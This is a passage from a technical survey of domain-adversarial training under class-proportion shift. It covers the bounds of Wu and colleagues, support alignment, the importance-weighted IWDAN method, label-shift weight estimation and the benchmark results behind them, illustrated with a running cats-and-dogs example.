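Under exact alignment, the target error in this example lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the condition is relaxed just enough to allow a perfect classifier, the target error can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both extremes score the same on the training objective.

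Wu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this problem affects every domain-adversarial method in the literature. They wanted an assumption about the data that would hold for any encoder that training might produce, rather than the assumption that the best joint error is small, which depends on the trained encoder.

### When source labels determine target labels

Their Theorem 4.3 relies on chains of similar photos. It has four conditions, each with room for exceptions.

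- The encoder doesn't stretch distances by more than a factor $L$, so $d(g(x),g(x'))\le L\,d(x,x')$ for any two photos.
- The density ratio is at most $1+\beta$ for all but a share $\delta_1$ of the target.
- Apart from a share $\delta_2$ of the source, the features of cats and dogs are at least a distance $\Delta$ apart.
- From all but a share $\delta_3$ of the target photos, a chain $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_m$ leads through other target photos to one that also occurs in the source. The photos at the two ends have the same label, and each step is shorter than $\Delta/L$.

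Then the target error is at most

$$\varepsilon_T\le(1+\beta)\,\varepsilon_S+3\delta_1+2(1+\beta)\,\delta_2+\delta_3 .$$

Each step along a chain moves the features by less than $L\times\Delta/L=\Delta$. Relaxed alignment keeps the features within the regions that the source features occupy, so none of them can fall in the gap between cats and dogs, and steps this small can't cross it. The whole chain therefore stays in one region. Its last photo also occurs in the source, where its features are in the right region, so the first photo's features must be in the right region too.

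For example, suppose the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, while the target contains medium-sized and large ones. We can go from a large cat to slightly smaller ones until we reach a medium-sized cat like those in the source, and we can do the same for dogs. If every such group is connected and reaches the source, and the source error and all the exceptions are zero, the target error is zero.

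The theorem rules out some of the encoders that caused problems earlier. Suppose every product photo in the source data has either a clear cushion or clear grass behind the animal, while home photos of cats include some similar cushions and everything between cushion and grass. An encoder that keeps only the background gives some home cats features that lie between those of cushion and grass. No product photo has those features, so the density ratio is unbounded there and the encoder violates the alignment condition.

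### Is the chain assumption realistic?

The assumption is most plausible when the domains differ in something that varies gradually, such as size, lighting or camera angle, and their ranges overlap. It fails if no input can occur in both domains, because then no chain reaches the source. This excludes the interval example and the benchmark that goes from plain MNIST digits to digits on colour photographs, so the theorem can't explain DANN's success on that benchmark. Wu and colleagues mention completely separate domains as a case for future work.

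The exact assumption also requires more than the existence of chains. Alignment may fail for some photos, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the chains must still exist after removing any set of target photos with a total share of up to $\delta_1+(1+\beta)\delta_2$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.02$, this is 5% of the home photos. If cats in some narrow range of sizes make up only 3% of the home photos and are the only link to the larger cats, all the larger cats have to count as exceptions. This increases $\delta_3$ and can make the bound useless. Similarly, the chains have nowhere to end if medium-sized animals make up less than 2% of the shop's photos.

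The bound can be large even when few photos are exceptions. If the source error is also 0.02 and $\delta_3=0.05$, the bound on target error is $0.03+0.06+0.06+0.05=0.20$.

Developers can check the first three conditions without target labels, although a useful $L$ is hard to calculate for a deep network. They can't check the fourth. They could search the unlabelled home photos for chains, but the nearest neighbours in a dataset of images are usually too far apart for such small steps, and a chain wouldn't prove that the photos at its ends have the same label.

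The relaxed objective does not keep $L$ small. Wu and colleagues penalized large encoder weights, which only indirectly encourages a small $L$. In one synthetic test, a version with the relaxed Wasserstein distance fell to 20% accuracy in two of five runs, even though $\beta$ was large enough. The encoder's weights were clearly larger in those runs, which probably means $L$ was larger too. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence, since large weights may also accompany other training failures.

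### Aligning only the supports

Some later methods drop $\beta$ and require only that the same features occur in both domains, however common they are in each. The set of feature values that occur in a domain is called its support. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, measure the difference between two supports by

$$D_\triangle=\mathbb E_S\big[d(Z,\operatorname{supp}p_T)\big]+\mathbb E_T\big[d(Z,\operatorname{supp}p_S)\big],$$

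which is the average distance from a source feature to the nearest target feature, plus the same in the other direction. It is zero exactly when the supports are equal.

Applying the relaxed Wasserstein distance in both directions and letting $\beta$ grow without limit gives a distance between the supports of the two distributions. Equal distributions imply a bounded density ratio, and a bounded ratio in both directions implies equal supports, but neither implication holds in reverse.

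Nearest features are hard to find in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so Tong and colleagues compare the discriminator's outputs, which are single numbers. They prove that with an ideal discriminator trained on log loss, the source and target outputs have the same support if and only if the source and target features do. (The proof assumes that the densities on the supports are neither too high nor too close to zero.) The discriminator used for the ordinary Wasserstein distance doesn't always have this property.

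For example, suppose the outputs for four product photos are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and those for four home photos are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Every output has an identical one in the other domain, so the support distance is zero. A Wasserstein distance would pair the sorted lists one to one, matching one product photo's 0 with a home photo's 1, so the average distance would be 0.25.

Small batches distort this comparison. If a batch of home photos contains no dogs, the product photos of dogs have no close match, and the penalty pushes the encoder to change features that were fine. Tong and colleagues found that training on small batches alone produced results closer to ordinary alignment. They therefore store up to 1,000 recent discriminator outputs from each domain and search these for nearest neighbours as well.

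With no $\beta$ to choose, developers don't have to guess how far the class proportions differ, but they lose the limit on density mismatch. The classifier could fail on a feature found in 1% of product photos and 60% of home photos, even if the two supports are identical. Dhouib and Maghsudi show that another assumption can replace the limit on density mismatch: the disagreement between two classifiers grows only gradually with distance. If neither classifier makes source errors, they never disagree on the source, so they can't disagree much on target features close to the source support. The resulting bound still includes a best joint error, which cross-label matching can raise.

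Requiring overlap in both directions can also do harm. If the shop sells products for rabbits but nobody at home has a rabbit, the first term of $D_\triangle$ penalizes the encoder until some home photos resemble the shop's rabbits. Tong and colleagues suggest using only one of the two terms when some source classes are missing from the target. Keeping only the second would require each target feature to occur in the source, but would not require each source feature to occur in the target.

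### Supports for each class

Support alignment doesn't specify which part of the source a home photo should match. A home photo of a cat whose features lie between those of the shop's cats and dogs can move to either. *CASUAL* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023) tries to prevent this by aligning the supports class by class. Within each class, it measures the distances from target features to source features and from source features to target features, and weights them by the class proportions.

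This distance depends on target labels, so the method uses the classifier's predictions instead. It aligns the joint support of features and predicted labels, which avoids having to estimate the target's class proportions. The distance between these joint supports is zero under the same condition as the class-by-class distance. If the classifier labels the home cat correctly, the method pulls it towards the shop's cats, even if the dogs are closer.

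The training objective also penalizes uncertain predictions on target photos and predictions that change when the photo changes slightly. These penalties push the class boundary away from regions with many photos. Like Wu and colleagues' theorem, they rely on similar photos having the same label, and they help only if each class forms well-separated clusters.

Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper bound on target error that includes their class-by-class distance and a best joint error, which they assume to be small. Their method reduces the influence of uncertain predictions, but this doesn't help when a prediction is confident and wrong. If the encoder has swapped home cats and dogs, the classifier labels each home cat "dog", and the cat's features match those of the shop's dogs. The distance computed from predicted labels is then zero, even though every target prediction is wrong.

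## Can reweighting the classes make alignment safe?

Reweighting the source classes can remove the error that unequal class proportions force on aligned features. If developers know that cats make up 50% of the product photos and 75% of the home photos, they can count each product photo of a cat 1.5 times and each product photo of a dog 0.5 times, and then align the features. But without target labels they have to estimate these weights, and the estimate can be wrong even when every training loss looks perfect.

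### Matching features within each class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues base this approach on an assumption that they call generalized label shift. An encoder satisfies it if the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains:

$$p_S(z\mid y)=p_T(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every class } y .$$

Ordinary label shift requires the images in each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which is often unrealistic. For example, this fails when the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, because no image occurs in both domains. Generalized label shift requires only that the encoder's features, such as the outline of a digit, have the same distribution in both domains within each class.

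An encoder that always outputs the correct label satisfies this condition. Every cat has the feature "cat" and every dog has the feature "dog", so the features within each class are identical in the two domains. Plain alignment would penalize this encoder, because 50% of the product photos and 75% of the home photos have the feature "cat".

An encoder that gives every photo the same features also satisfies generalized label shift, so the condition is useful only together with an accurate source classifier.

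### The reweighted objective

Developers can't compare the features of home cats with those of the shop's cats directly, because they don't know which home photos show cats. But generalized label shift has a consequence that doesn't involve individual target labels. Let $p_y$ and $q_y$ be the source and target shares of class $y$, and let $w_y=q_y/p_y$ be its class weight. Then

$$p_T(z)=\sum_y q_y\,p_T(z\mid y)=\sum_y q_y\,p_S(z\mid y)=\sum_y w_y\,p_S(z,y).$$

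The middle step uses generalized label shift. The last expression is the distribution of the source features after weighting each example of class $y$ by $w_y$. So the practical objective is to match the target features to this reweighted source.

In the pet example, the weights are 1.5 for cats and 0.5 for dogs. The encoder that outputs the correct label now incurs no penalty, since the feature "cat" makes up $1.5\times 0.5=0.75$ of the reweighted source and 0.75 of the target. The density ratio limit of Wu and colleagues also permits this encoder, but unlike class weights, which fix a ratio for every class, it leaves open how much more common each feature becomes.

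### Estimating the weights without target labels

Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimated the weights by adapting a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018 for ordinary label shift. The method uses the classifier's mistakes on the source to correct its predictions on the target.

Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source photos that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. These numbers form the confusion matrix $C$. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of target photos that the classifier assigns to class $i$. Under generalized label shift, the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains, so

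$$\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j ,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w=C^{-1}\mu$$

if the matrix is invertible.

Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of the shop's cats and 90% of its dogs. Half the product photos show each animal, so 45% are dogs that it calls dogs, 5% are cats that it calls dogs, and so on. If 25% of the home photos show dogs, it calls $0.9\times0.25+0.1\times0.75=0.30$ of them dogs and 0.70 cats. Developers observe these two shares and solve

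$$0.45\,w_{\text{dog}}+0.05\,w_{\text{cat}}=0.30,\qquad 0.05\,w_{\text{dog}}+0.45\,w_{\text{cat}}=0.70 .$$

The solution is $w_{\text{dog}}=0.5$ and $w_{\text{cat}}=1.5$, which is correct. If developers had simply counted predictions, they would have got 0.6 and 1.4.

The correction amplifies sampling noise more when the classifier is poor. If the observed share of cats is too high by 0.01, the estimated weight for cats rises by 0.025 in this example. With a classifier that is right only 60% of the time in each class, it would rise by 0.10. Inverting the matrix can also produce negative weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore minimize $\lVert \mu-Cw\rVert^2$ over the weights, requiring that no weight is negative and that the implied target shares $w_y p_y$ add up to 1.

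### The training loop

Importance-weighted DANN (IWDAN) estimates the weights while it trains the network. It works as follows.

1. Set all class weights to 1.
2. On each batch, update the discriminator, encoder and classifier as in ordinary DANN, but multiply each source example's contribution to the domain loss by its class weight.
3. During the same pass through the data, add up the classifier's predicted probabilities, separately for each true class on the source and all together on the target. These sums give estimates of $C$ and $\mu$.
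4. At the end of the pass, solve for new weights and average them with the old ones. Then reset the sums and begin the next pass.

If $d$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a feature came from the source, the domain loss for $n$ examples from each domain is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w_{y_i}\log d\big(g(x_i^S)\big)+\log\big(1-d(g(x_i^T))\big)\Big].$$

If a batch of product photos has 32 cats and 32 dogs, reweighting counts the cats as 48 photos and the dogs as 16, so 75% of the weight is on cats. With an ideal discriminator, the encoder minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the reweighted source features and the target features.

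Step 4 averages the old weight and the new estimate equally. If every new estimate for cats were 1.5, the weight in use would go from 1 to 1.25, then 1.375, then 1.44. Averaging slows the correction but reduces the effect of a bad estimate early in training.

The classification loss is also weighted, but its weights don't depend on the target. Each example of class $y$ gets a weight of $1/(k\,p_y)$, where $k$ is the number of classes, so every class has the same total weight. If 90% of the product photos showed dogs and the rest showed cats, each dog would get a weight of 0.56 and each cat a weight of 5. This keeps the network from neglecting a class that is rare in the shop but may be common at home.

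The same change works for conditional adversarial training (CDAN), where the discriminator receives the classifier's predictions as well as the features. If the class proportions are the same in both domains and the classifier is correct in both, making the domains indistinguishable to this discriminator matches the features within each class, as generalized label shift requires. This fails when the proportions differ, so the weighted version, IWCDAN, multiplies the source terms of its domain loss by the same class weights.

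Conditioning on the prediction gives an ideal discriminator no new information, because the prediction is a function of the features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. Any advantage of the conditional version must therefore come from what a limited discriminator can learn in practice.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 limits the difference between source and target error. It uses the worst per-class source error $B$, which is the highest error rate on any single source class. It also uses $\Delta$, the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. Then

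$$|\varepsilon_S-\varepsilon_T|\;\le\;B\sum_y|p_y-q_y|+2(k-1)\Delta .$$

In the pet example, the shares differ by 0.25 for each class, so the differences sum to 0.5. With $B=0.10$ and $\Delta=0.02$, source and target error differ by at most $0.05+0.04=0.09$.

The first term is small if the classifier is accurate on every source class, even a rare one. This is why the training loop balances the classes in the classification loss. The second term is zero under generalized label shift, because a classifier makes the same mistakes on features that have the same distribution.

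This bound doesn't contain the unknown labelling functions on the features, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues present as an advantage. But it does contain $\Delta$, which developers can't measure without target labels either. The bound is also weak when there are many classes, because it multiplies $\Delta$ by $2(k-1)$. With 65 classes, a $\Delta$ of only 0.01 adds 1.28 to the bound, more than any possible difference in error.

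If generalized label shift holds exactly, Theorem 3.2 gives a simpler result:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\le 2B .$$

Each domain's error is an average of the same per-class error rates, weighted by that domain's class proportions, so neither domain's error can exceed the highest rate. If the highest rate is 0.10, the target error is at most 0.10, whatever the target proportions are. If the encoder gives every photo the same features, the classifier gets one whole class wrong, so $B=1$ and the theorem gives no useful bound on the target error.

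So developers need generalized label shift, but training only enforces one of its consequences, a match between the overall feature distributions. Theorem 3.3 gives conditions under which this match also implies generalized label shift. It assumes that every class occurs in the target, and that the feature space divides into one region per class, with the features of every source and target example in the region for its true class. Generalized label shift then holds if the target features match the source features reweighted with the true weights.

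The proof treats each region separately. Only cats have features in the cat region, so matching the features there means that 0.75 times the distribution of home cats equals 0.75 times the distribution of the shop's cats, and the two distributions are therefore the same. If home dogs could also fall in the region, they might make up for missing cats, and the totals could match even if the distributions for each class didn't.

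This clustering condition assumes much of what developers want to achieve. It says that home cats already lie in the same region as the shop's cats, in which case the rule that assigns each region its class is right on every photo in both domains. Theorem 3.4 relaxes the condition by allowing some errors. It limits the total variation distance between the source and target features of any class to

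$$\frac{w_{\max}\,\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T+\sqrt{8D}}{q_{\min}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest class weight, $q_{\min}$ is the smallest target share, and $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence that remains after reweighting. The target error is part of this formula, so the theorem can't certify that the target error is low. It does show that, with zero source error and exact reweighted alignment, the target error is zero if and only if generalized label shift holds.

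### The estimate assumes what training is meant to achieve

The equation for the weights is valid only under generalized label shift. The features don't satisfy this condition early in training, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that the features may never satisfy it.

Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 90% of the cats in the shop photos but only 70% of those in the home photos, and 90% of the dogs in both. It then labels 55% of the home photos as cats. The correction assumes that accuracy on cats is still 90%, so it gives cats a weight of 1.125, which implies that 56% of the home photos show cats when 75% actually do.

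This happened in one of their experiments, where the source was USPS, a set of handwritten digits, and the target was MNIST. The source included only 30% of the USPS examples of digits 0 to 4. The table gives the weights they estimated from three trained networks for four of the ten digits, and the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights for all ten.

| | Digit 3 | Digit 4 | Digit 7 | Digit 9 | Distance from true weights |
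|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2.24 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Source-only training | 1.49 | 4.21 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.31 |
| DANN | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| IWDAN | 1.96 | 2.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The weights estimated from source-only training were slightly worse than no correction, since setting every weight to 1 would have given a distance of 2.16. The network misclassified 38% of the target's nines and 24% of its sixes as fours, and the estimate counted these mistakes as extra fours. IWDAN's weights were much better but still had errors where its classifier did. It misclassified 11% of the sevens as nines, and its weight was too low for 7 and too high for 9.

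Expectation-maximization (EM), another common method, has the same dependence. It starts with a guess at the target class shares, adjusts each prediction to fit them, averages the adjusted predictions to get new shares, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that such methods need a classifier that is already reasonably accurate on the target. The original EM paper stated this assumption, but later work rarely mentions it.

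### Weights can be stable and wrong

Further training doesn't necessarily correct wrong weights. By Lemma 3.3, if the source error is zero and the target features match the source features reweighted with some set of weights, the estimate returns exactly those weights, whether or not they are the true ones.

Suppose the current weights are 1.2 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, and the encoder has matched the home photos to the reweighted source, which is 60% cats. The classifier makes no source errors, so its confusion matrix is diagonal, and it calls 60% of the home photos cats. The estimated weight for cats is therefore $0.60/0.50=1.2$ again. The weights have stopped changing and every loss is at its minimum, but 75% of the home photos show cats, so the classifier mislabels at least 15% of them.

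The weights therefore have to improve before alignment is complete. Suppose the source error is zero and the predicted target share of a class lies between the share implied by its current weight and the true share. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a new estimate of the weight is then at least as close to the truth as the current one. If the current weight of 1.2 implies 60% cats and the classifier predicts 68%, the new estimate is 1.36, which is closer to the true weight of 1.5. In their experiments this condition held for most classes, though not for all of them early in training. They say they don't fully understand how the weights develop.

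Like the density ratio limit, estimated weights allow an encoder to swap home cats and dogs. The classifier then labels 75% of the home photos as dogs, so the estimated weights are 1.5 for dogs and 0.5 for cats. The reweighted source matches the target exactly, even though every target prediction is wrong.

With the true weights, this swap would create a mismatch, because 75% of the target would have dog features and only 25% of the reweighted source would. But a partial swap could still avoid a mismatch. In every 100 home photos, the encoder could give cat features to all 25 dogs and dog features to 25 of the 75 cats. The table compares the possible target errors in the pet example when the source error is zero and alignment is exact.

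| Weights used for alignment | Lowest target error | Highest target error |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| True class weights | 0 | 0.50 |
| Estimated weights that have stopped changing | 0 | 1 |

Reweighting makes a perfect classifier possible in both of the last two rows. But the estimated weights adjust to any division of the home photos into predicted cats and dogs, so the domain loss no longer constrains how many photos are classified as cats. Training reaches the right division only if something else, such as the network's architecture, favours it.

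### Better estimates under the same assumption

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, improve the estimates for ordinary label shift by computing a range for each weight instead of a single value. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted target share, and keep all the non-negative weights consistent with some combination of values in these intervals. They then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight.

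If a few thousand photos from each domain are enough to estimate every entry in the pet example to within 0.02, the weight for cats lies between 1.35 and 1.65, so between 67.5% and 82.5% of the home photos show cats. As long as the intervals for the entries are valid, this range contains the true share with at least a guaranteed probability, whatever the sample size. Earlier methods computed such ranges by solving the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers. Li and colleagues prove that their ranges are never wider than those.

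The guarantee requires exact label shift. Li and colleagues also tried their method on driving images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target, where that assumption probably fails. They used the weights to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. Even sets built with the true class weights fell short of 90%, which suggests that something besides the class proportions had changed. The sets based on confidence regions reached 90% because the width of the regions partly compensated for the violation. But the regions narrow as the sample grows, so more data removes this protection.

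*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) compares artificial and natural shifts more directly, by recalibrating the confidence scores of language models that act as judges. Under pure label shift, an EM correction without target labels lowered the average Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true class ratios lowered it to 0.173. On natural transfers between text datasets, EM was the only correction that did harm on average, with a harm rate of 49%. The paper tests ordinary label shift on fixed classifiers, and IWDAN may find better features during training. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a correction will help just because the class proportions have changed.

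The label shift assumption is most plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) gives this as the standard case and derives estimates with the smallest possible variance for it. Smaller variance doesn't help with conditional shift, where symptoms of the same disease differ between hospitals. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) allows some share of the source domains to be arbitrarily corrupted, but the others must still satisfy label shift.

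### Classes that occur in only one domain

Class weights can't account for a class that is missing from the source, because computing its weight would mean dividing by zero. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that every target label can occur in the source. Suppose 65% of the home photos show cats, 25% dogs and 10% rabbits, while the shop sells nothing for rabbits. If the encoder gives rabbits the same features as cats, the classifier labels 75% of the home photos as cats. The estimated weights are again 1.5 and 0.5, and alignment can be exact even though every rabbit is misclassified.

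A class that occurs only in the source is easier to handle. Its correct weight is 0, which removes it from the domain loss. But if the estimate is slightly above 0, alignment pushes the features of some home photos towards those of a class they can't belong to.

The source can also be missing part of a class. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study cases like bird photos where the source has landbirds on land and on water, but waterbirds only on land. The target also has waterbirds on water. Adversarial training may match this new group to one the source does contain, such as landbirds on water, which they call collapse. Reweighting the two classes can't fix this, because no weight on waterbirds adds examples of them on water.

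They assume instead that the features of each combination of bird and background are the same in both domains, and that the background of each target photo is known. Each target photo with water then shows either a landbird, whose features are known from the source, or a waterbird. Suppose 40% of these photos show landbirds. If 10% of the source's landbirds on water have a certain feature value, and 20% of all target photos with water have it, a target photo with water and that value shows a landbird with probability $0.4\times0.10/0.20=0.2$. Ying and colleagues estimate unknown proportions like the 40% by matching distributions, so their predictions also depend on the assumption about features.

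### Using a few target labels

A small labelled sample from the target can settle questions that unlabelled data can't. By labelling 100 randomly chosen home photos, developers could estimate the share of cats with a standard error of about 0.04, without assuming anything about the features. If the encoder had swapped the classes, the first few labels would show it.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the related problem of estimating how a classifier's scores are distributed within each target class. If the shift can take any form, source labels and unlabelled target inputs don't determine these distributions, but developers can estimate them by labelling a sample of target data. For $K$ classes and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, they need on the order of $K\log K/\epsilon^2$ labels, so halving the tolerated error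 takes about four times as many. This assumes they can sample each class separately. If they have to label photos as they arrive and only 1% show rabbits, they need about 100 labels for every rabbit.

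## Does the damage appear in trained networks, and do the repairs work?

The damage does appear in trained networks. When class proportions differed between domains, domain-adversarial training often gave lower target accuracy than source-only training, by about 30 percentage points in the worst cases. In milder tests it still helped on average, but by much less than usual. Relaxed and reweighted alignment recovered much of the lost accuracy on small benchmarks. But on a later, broader benchmark, an importance-weighted method often failed to beat source-only training.

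### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They converted all images to 16-by-16-pixel greyscale so that the same small network, with two convolutional layers, could process them.

In all four transfers, accuracy on the target test set rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Developers without target labels could measure only source accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

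The digits occur in different proportions in the three datasets, so the decline is consistent with the lower bound. But it could have other causes. Adversarial training can be unstable, and alignment can match the wrong digits even when the proportions are the same. Repeating the transfers with the same digit proportions in every dataset would have helped separate these explanations.

Instead, Zhao and colleagues made the proportions more unequal, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target. In one experiment they removed 70% of the MNIST digits from 0 to 4. In another they used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. If the digits were otherwise equally common, the total variation distance between the label distributions would be 0.27 in both experiments.

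Averaged over five runs, the decline was stronger than before, as the theory predicts. But these experiments used larger networks as well as different class proportions.

### Tests with a known ceiling

Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on artificial data. Each class formed a cloud of points in each domain, and the source and target clouds for the same class overlapped slightly. The two classes were equally common in the source but made up 10% and 90% of the target, so with exact alignment and no source errors, target accuracy could be at most 60%.

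Source-only training reached 89.4% accuracy, while DANN reached 59.1%, almost exactly the ceiling. DANN had mapped some examples from the larger target class to features that belonged to the other class in the source. When Wu and colleagues made the target classes equally common, DANN's accuracy was above 99%. The unequal class proportions therefore lowered its accuracy by about 40 points, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in the theory.

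They also tested transfers between MNIST and USPS. The source always had all ten digits in equal proportions, while the target had either all ten or only five. The table's last column gives results for relaxed alignment with sorted batches and $\beta=4$, which allows features to be up to five times as common in the target as in the source.

| Transfer | Target digits | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
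|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST to USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

When five digits are missing from the target, a classifier that makes no source errors on exactly aligned features must assign half the target images to those digits, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. DANN reached 57.6% in one case, which means it must have left the features partly unaligned or made errors on the source.

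Wu and colleagues write that DANN does much worse than source-only training when the proportions differ. This is true in three of the four cases, where DANN scored 12 to 31 points lower. In the fourth, DANN scored 7 points higher. Source-only training classified only 30% of the images correctly in that case, so a ceiling of 50% did little harm.

### Do the features still contain the right answer?

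A network with low target accuracy may have discarded the information it needs, or it may have kept it but attached the wrong labels to the features. Johansson and colleagues designed an experiment that helps distinguish these two cases.

One experiment used MNIST as both source and target but removed digits from the target one at a time. Source-only training should do well here because the source contains labelled examples of every digit in the target. But alignment has to map some target images to the features of missing digits. If the digits are equally common and three of them are missing, exact alignment forces a joint error of at least 0.30.

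Johansson and colleagues trained DANN at several penalty strengths between 0 and 0.6, where 0 is source-only training, 0.5 is the standard method, and values above 0.5 put alignment first. Target accuracy fell steadily as they removed more digits. When they repeated the experiment with MNIST digits on colour photographs as the target, DANN helped while the difference in proportions was small, but as the difference grew it eventually did no better than source-only training.

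They then froze each trained encoder and fitted a new classifier to its features using the target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. So the aligned features still contained enough information to recognize the target digits, and the original classifier failed because it had learned its rule from the source data.

This doesn't mean the best joint error was low. In the interval example, a classifier refitted on target labels would classify every target input correctly but misclassify every source input. To measure the best joint error, Johansson and colleagues would have had to fit one classifier to labels from both domains.

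The result suggests that developers who obtain target labels might only need to replace the classifier, if it no longer has to work on the source.

### Which digits does alignment confuse?

Tachet des Combes and colleagues published the full pattern of mistakes for a transfer from USPS to MNIST that kept only 30% of the source examples of digits 0 to 4. The table gives three networks' accuracy on four of the MNIST digits and on average.

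| MNIST digit | Source-only | DANN | IWDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 70.8% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 63.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 17.6% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Average | 74.5% | 86.7% | 94.4% |

DANN was more accurate than source-only training overall, mainly because it learned to recognize nines. But it was much worse at fours, labelling 18% of them as nines, compared with 0.4% for source-only training. It also labelled 16% of the ones as eights, up from 2%, and 26% of the threes as fives, up from 20%.

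In each of these confusions, DANN mistook a digit that was rarer in the source than in the target for one that was more common in the source. Unequal proportions should cause this kind of cross-label matching. Reweighting the classes mostly removed it. IWDAN labelled only 2% of the fours as nines and 0.3% of the ones as eights, but it still labelled 9% of the threes as fives.

The lower bound doesn't determine which classes will lose accuracy. DANN correctly classified 90% of the twos, even though twos were about twice as common in the target as in the source. It also correctly classified 96% of the zeros, but their share was nearly the same in both domains because USPS already has extra zeros.

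We can use the same figures to estimate how far alignment had gone. Digits 0 to 4 made up about 29% of the reduced source and half of the target. If we treat the MNIST digits as equally common, DANN assigned about 41% of the target images to these five classes. Exact alignment with no source errors would have lowered this share to about 29%, so DANN had moved less than half of the way from 50% to 29%.

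### How large is the loss on standard benchmarks?

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran tests with ResNet-50 on three sets of object images. VisDA has 12 classes and tests transfer from computer-rendered images to real photographs. Office-31 has 31 classes of office objects from three image collections, for six transfers. Office-Home has 65 classes in four styles, including clip art and product photos, for 12 transfers.

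They ran every transfer on the original data and again after keeping only 30% of the source examples in the first half of the classes. The table gives target accuracy averaged over five runs and all transfers in each dataset.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | IWDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Digits, reduced source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
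| VisDA, reduced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% |
| Office-31 | 77.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Office-31, reduced source | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| Office-Home | 56.4% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Office-Home, reduced source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% |

On these averages, DANN never did worse than source-only training, but its advantage fell from 16 points to 8 on digits and from 13 to 4 on VisDA, and almost disappeared on the two office datasets.

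Some individual transfers had losses that are not visible in the averages. On Office-31 with a reduced source, DANN did worse than source-only training on five of the six transfers, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. A gain of 7 points on the remaining transfer, from Amazon to webcam pictures, kept the average change slightly positive. On Office-Home with a reduced source, DANN did worse on five of the 12 transfers, but never by more than a point.

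These losses are much smaller than those Wu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the shift was milder, since every class still occurred in both domains. If the classes were equally common to begin with, removing 70% of the examples from half of them creates a total variation distance of about 0.27, compared with 0.5 for removing five of ten digits entirely.

Another reason may be how Tachet des Combes and colleagues measured accuracy. They tested each network on the target after every pass through the data and reported the best result. On the digits with a reduced source, DANN's accuracy fell after the first few passes, so its final accuracy was lower than the one reported. They chose this measure to be fair to DANN, and it makes IWDAN's advantage a conservative estimate.

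But it also makes DANN look safer than it would be in practice, because choosing the best pass requires target labels. Developers without them might train for a fixed time, or until the source accuracy and domain loss stop improving, and end up with a network from the declining phase.

### Do the bounds explain the size of the losses?

To study the effect of class proportions more systematically, Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 transfers from MNIST to USPS. They drew 50 random sets of fractions specifying how much of each digit to keep, from 10% to 100%, and applied each set once to the source and once to the target. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target label distributions ranged from 0.006 to 0.095.

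Under perfect alignment, the Jensen-Shannon lower bound on joint error is half the divergence, or at most about 5 points on these tasks. (The published divergences match calculations with natural logarithms. In bits, the largest is about 0.14, which raises the maximum bound to 7 points.) The bound alone therefore can't explain larger losses.

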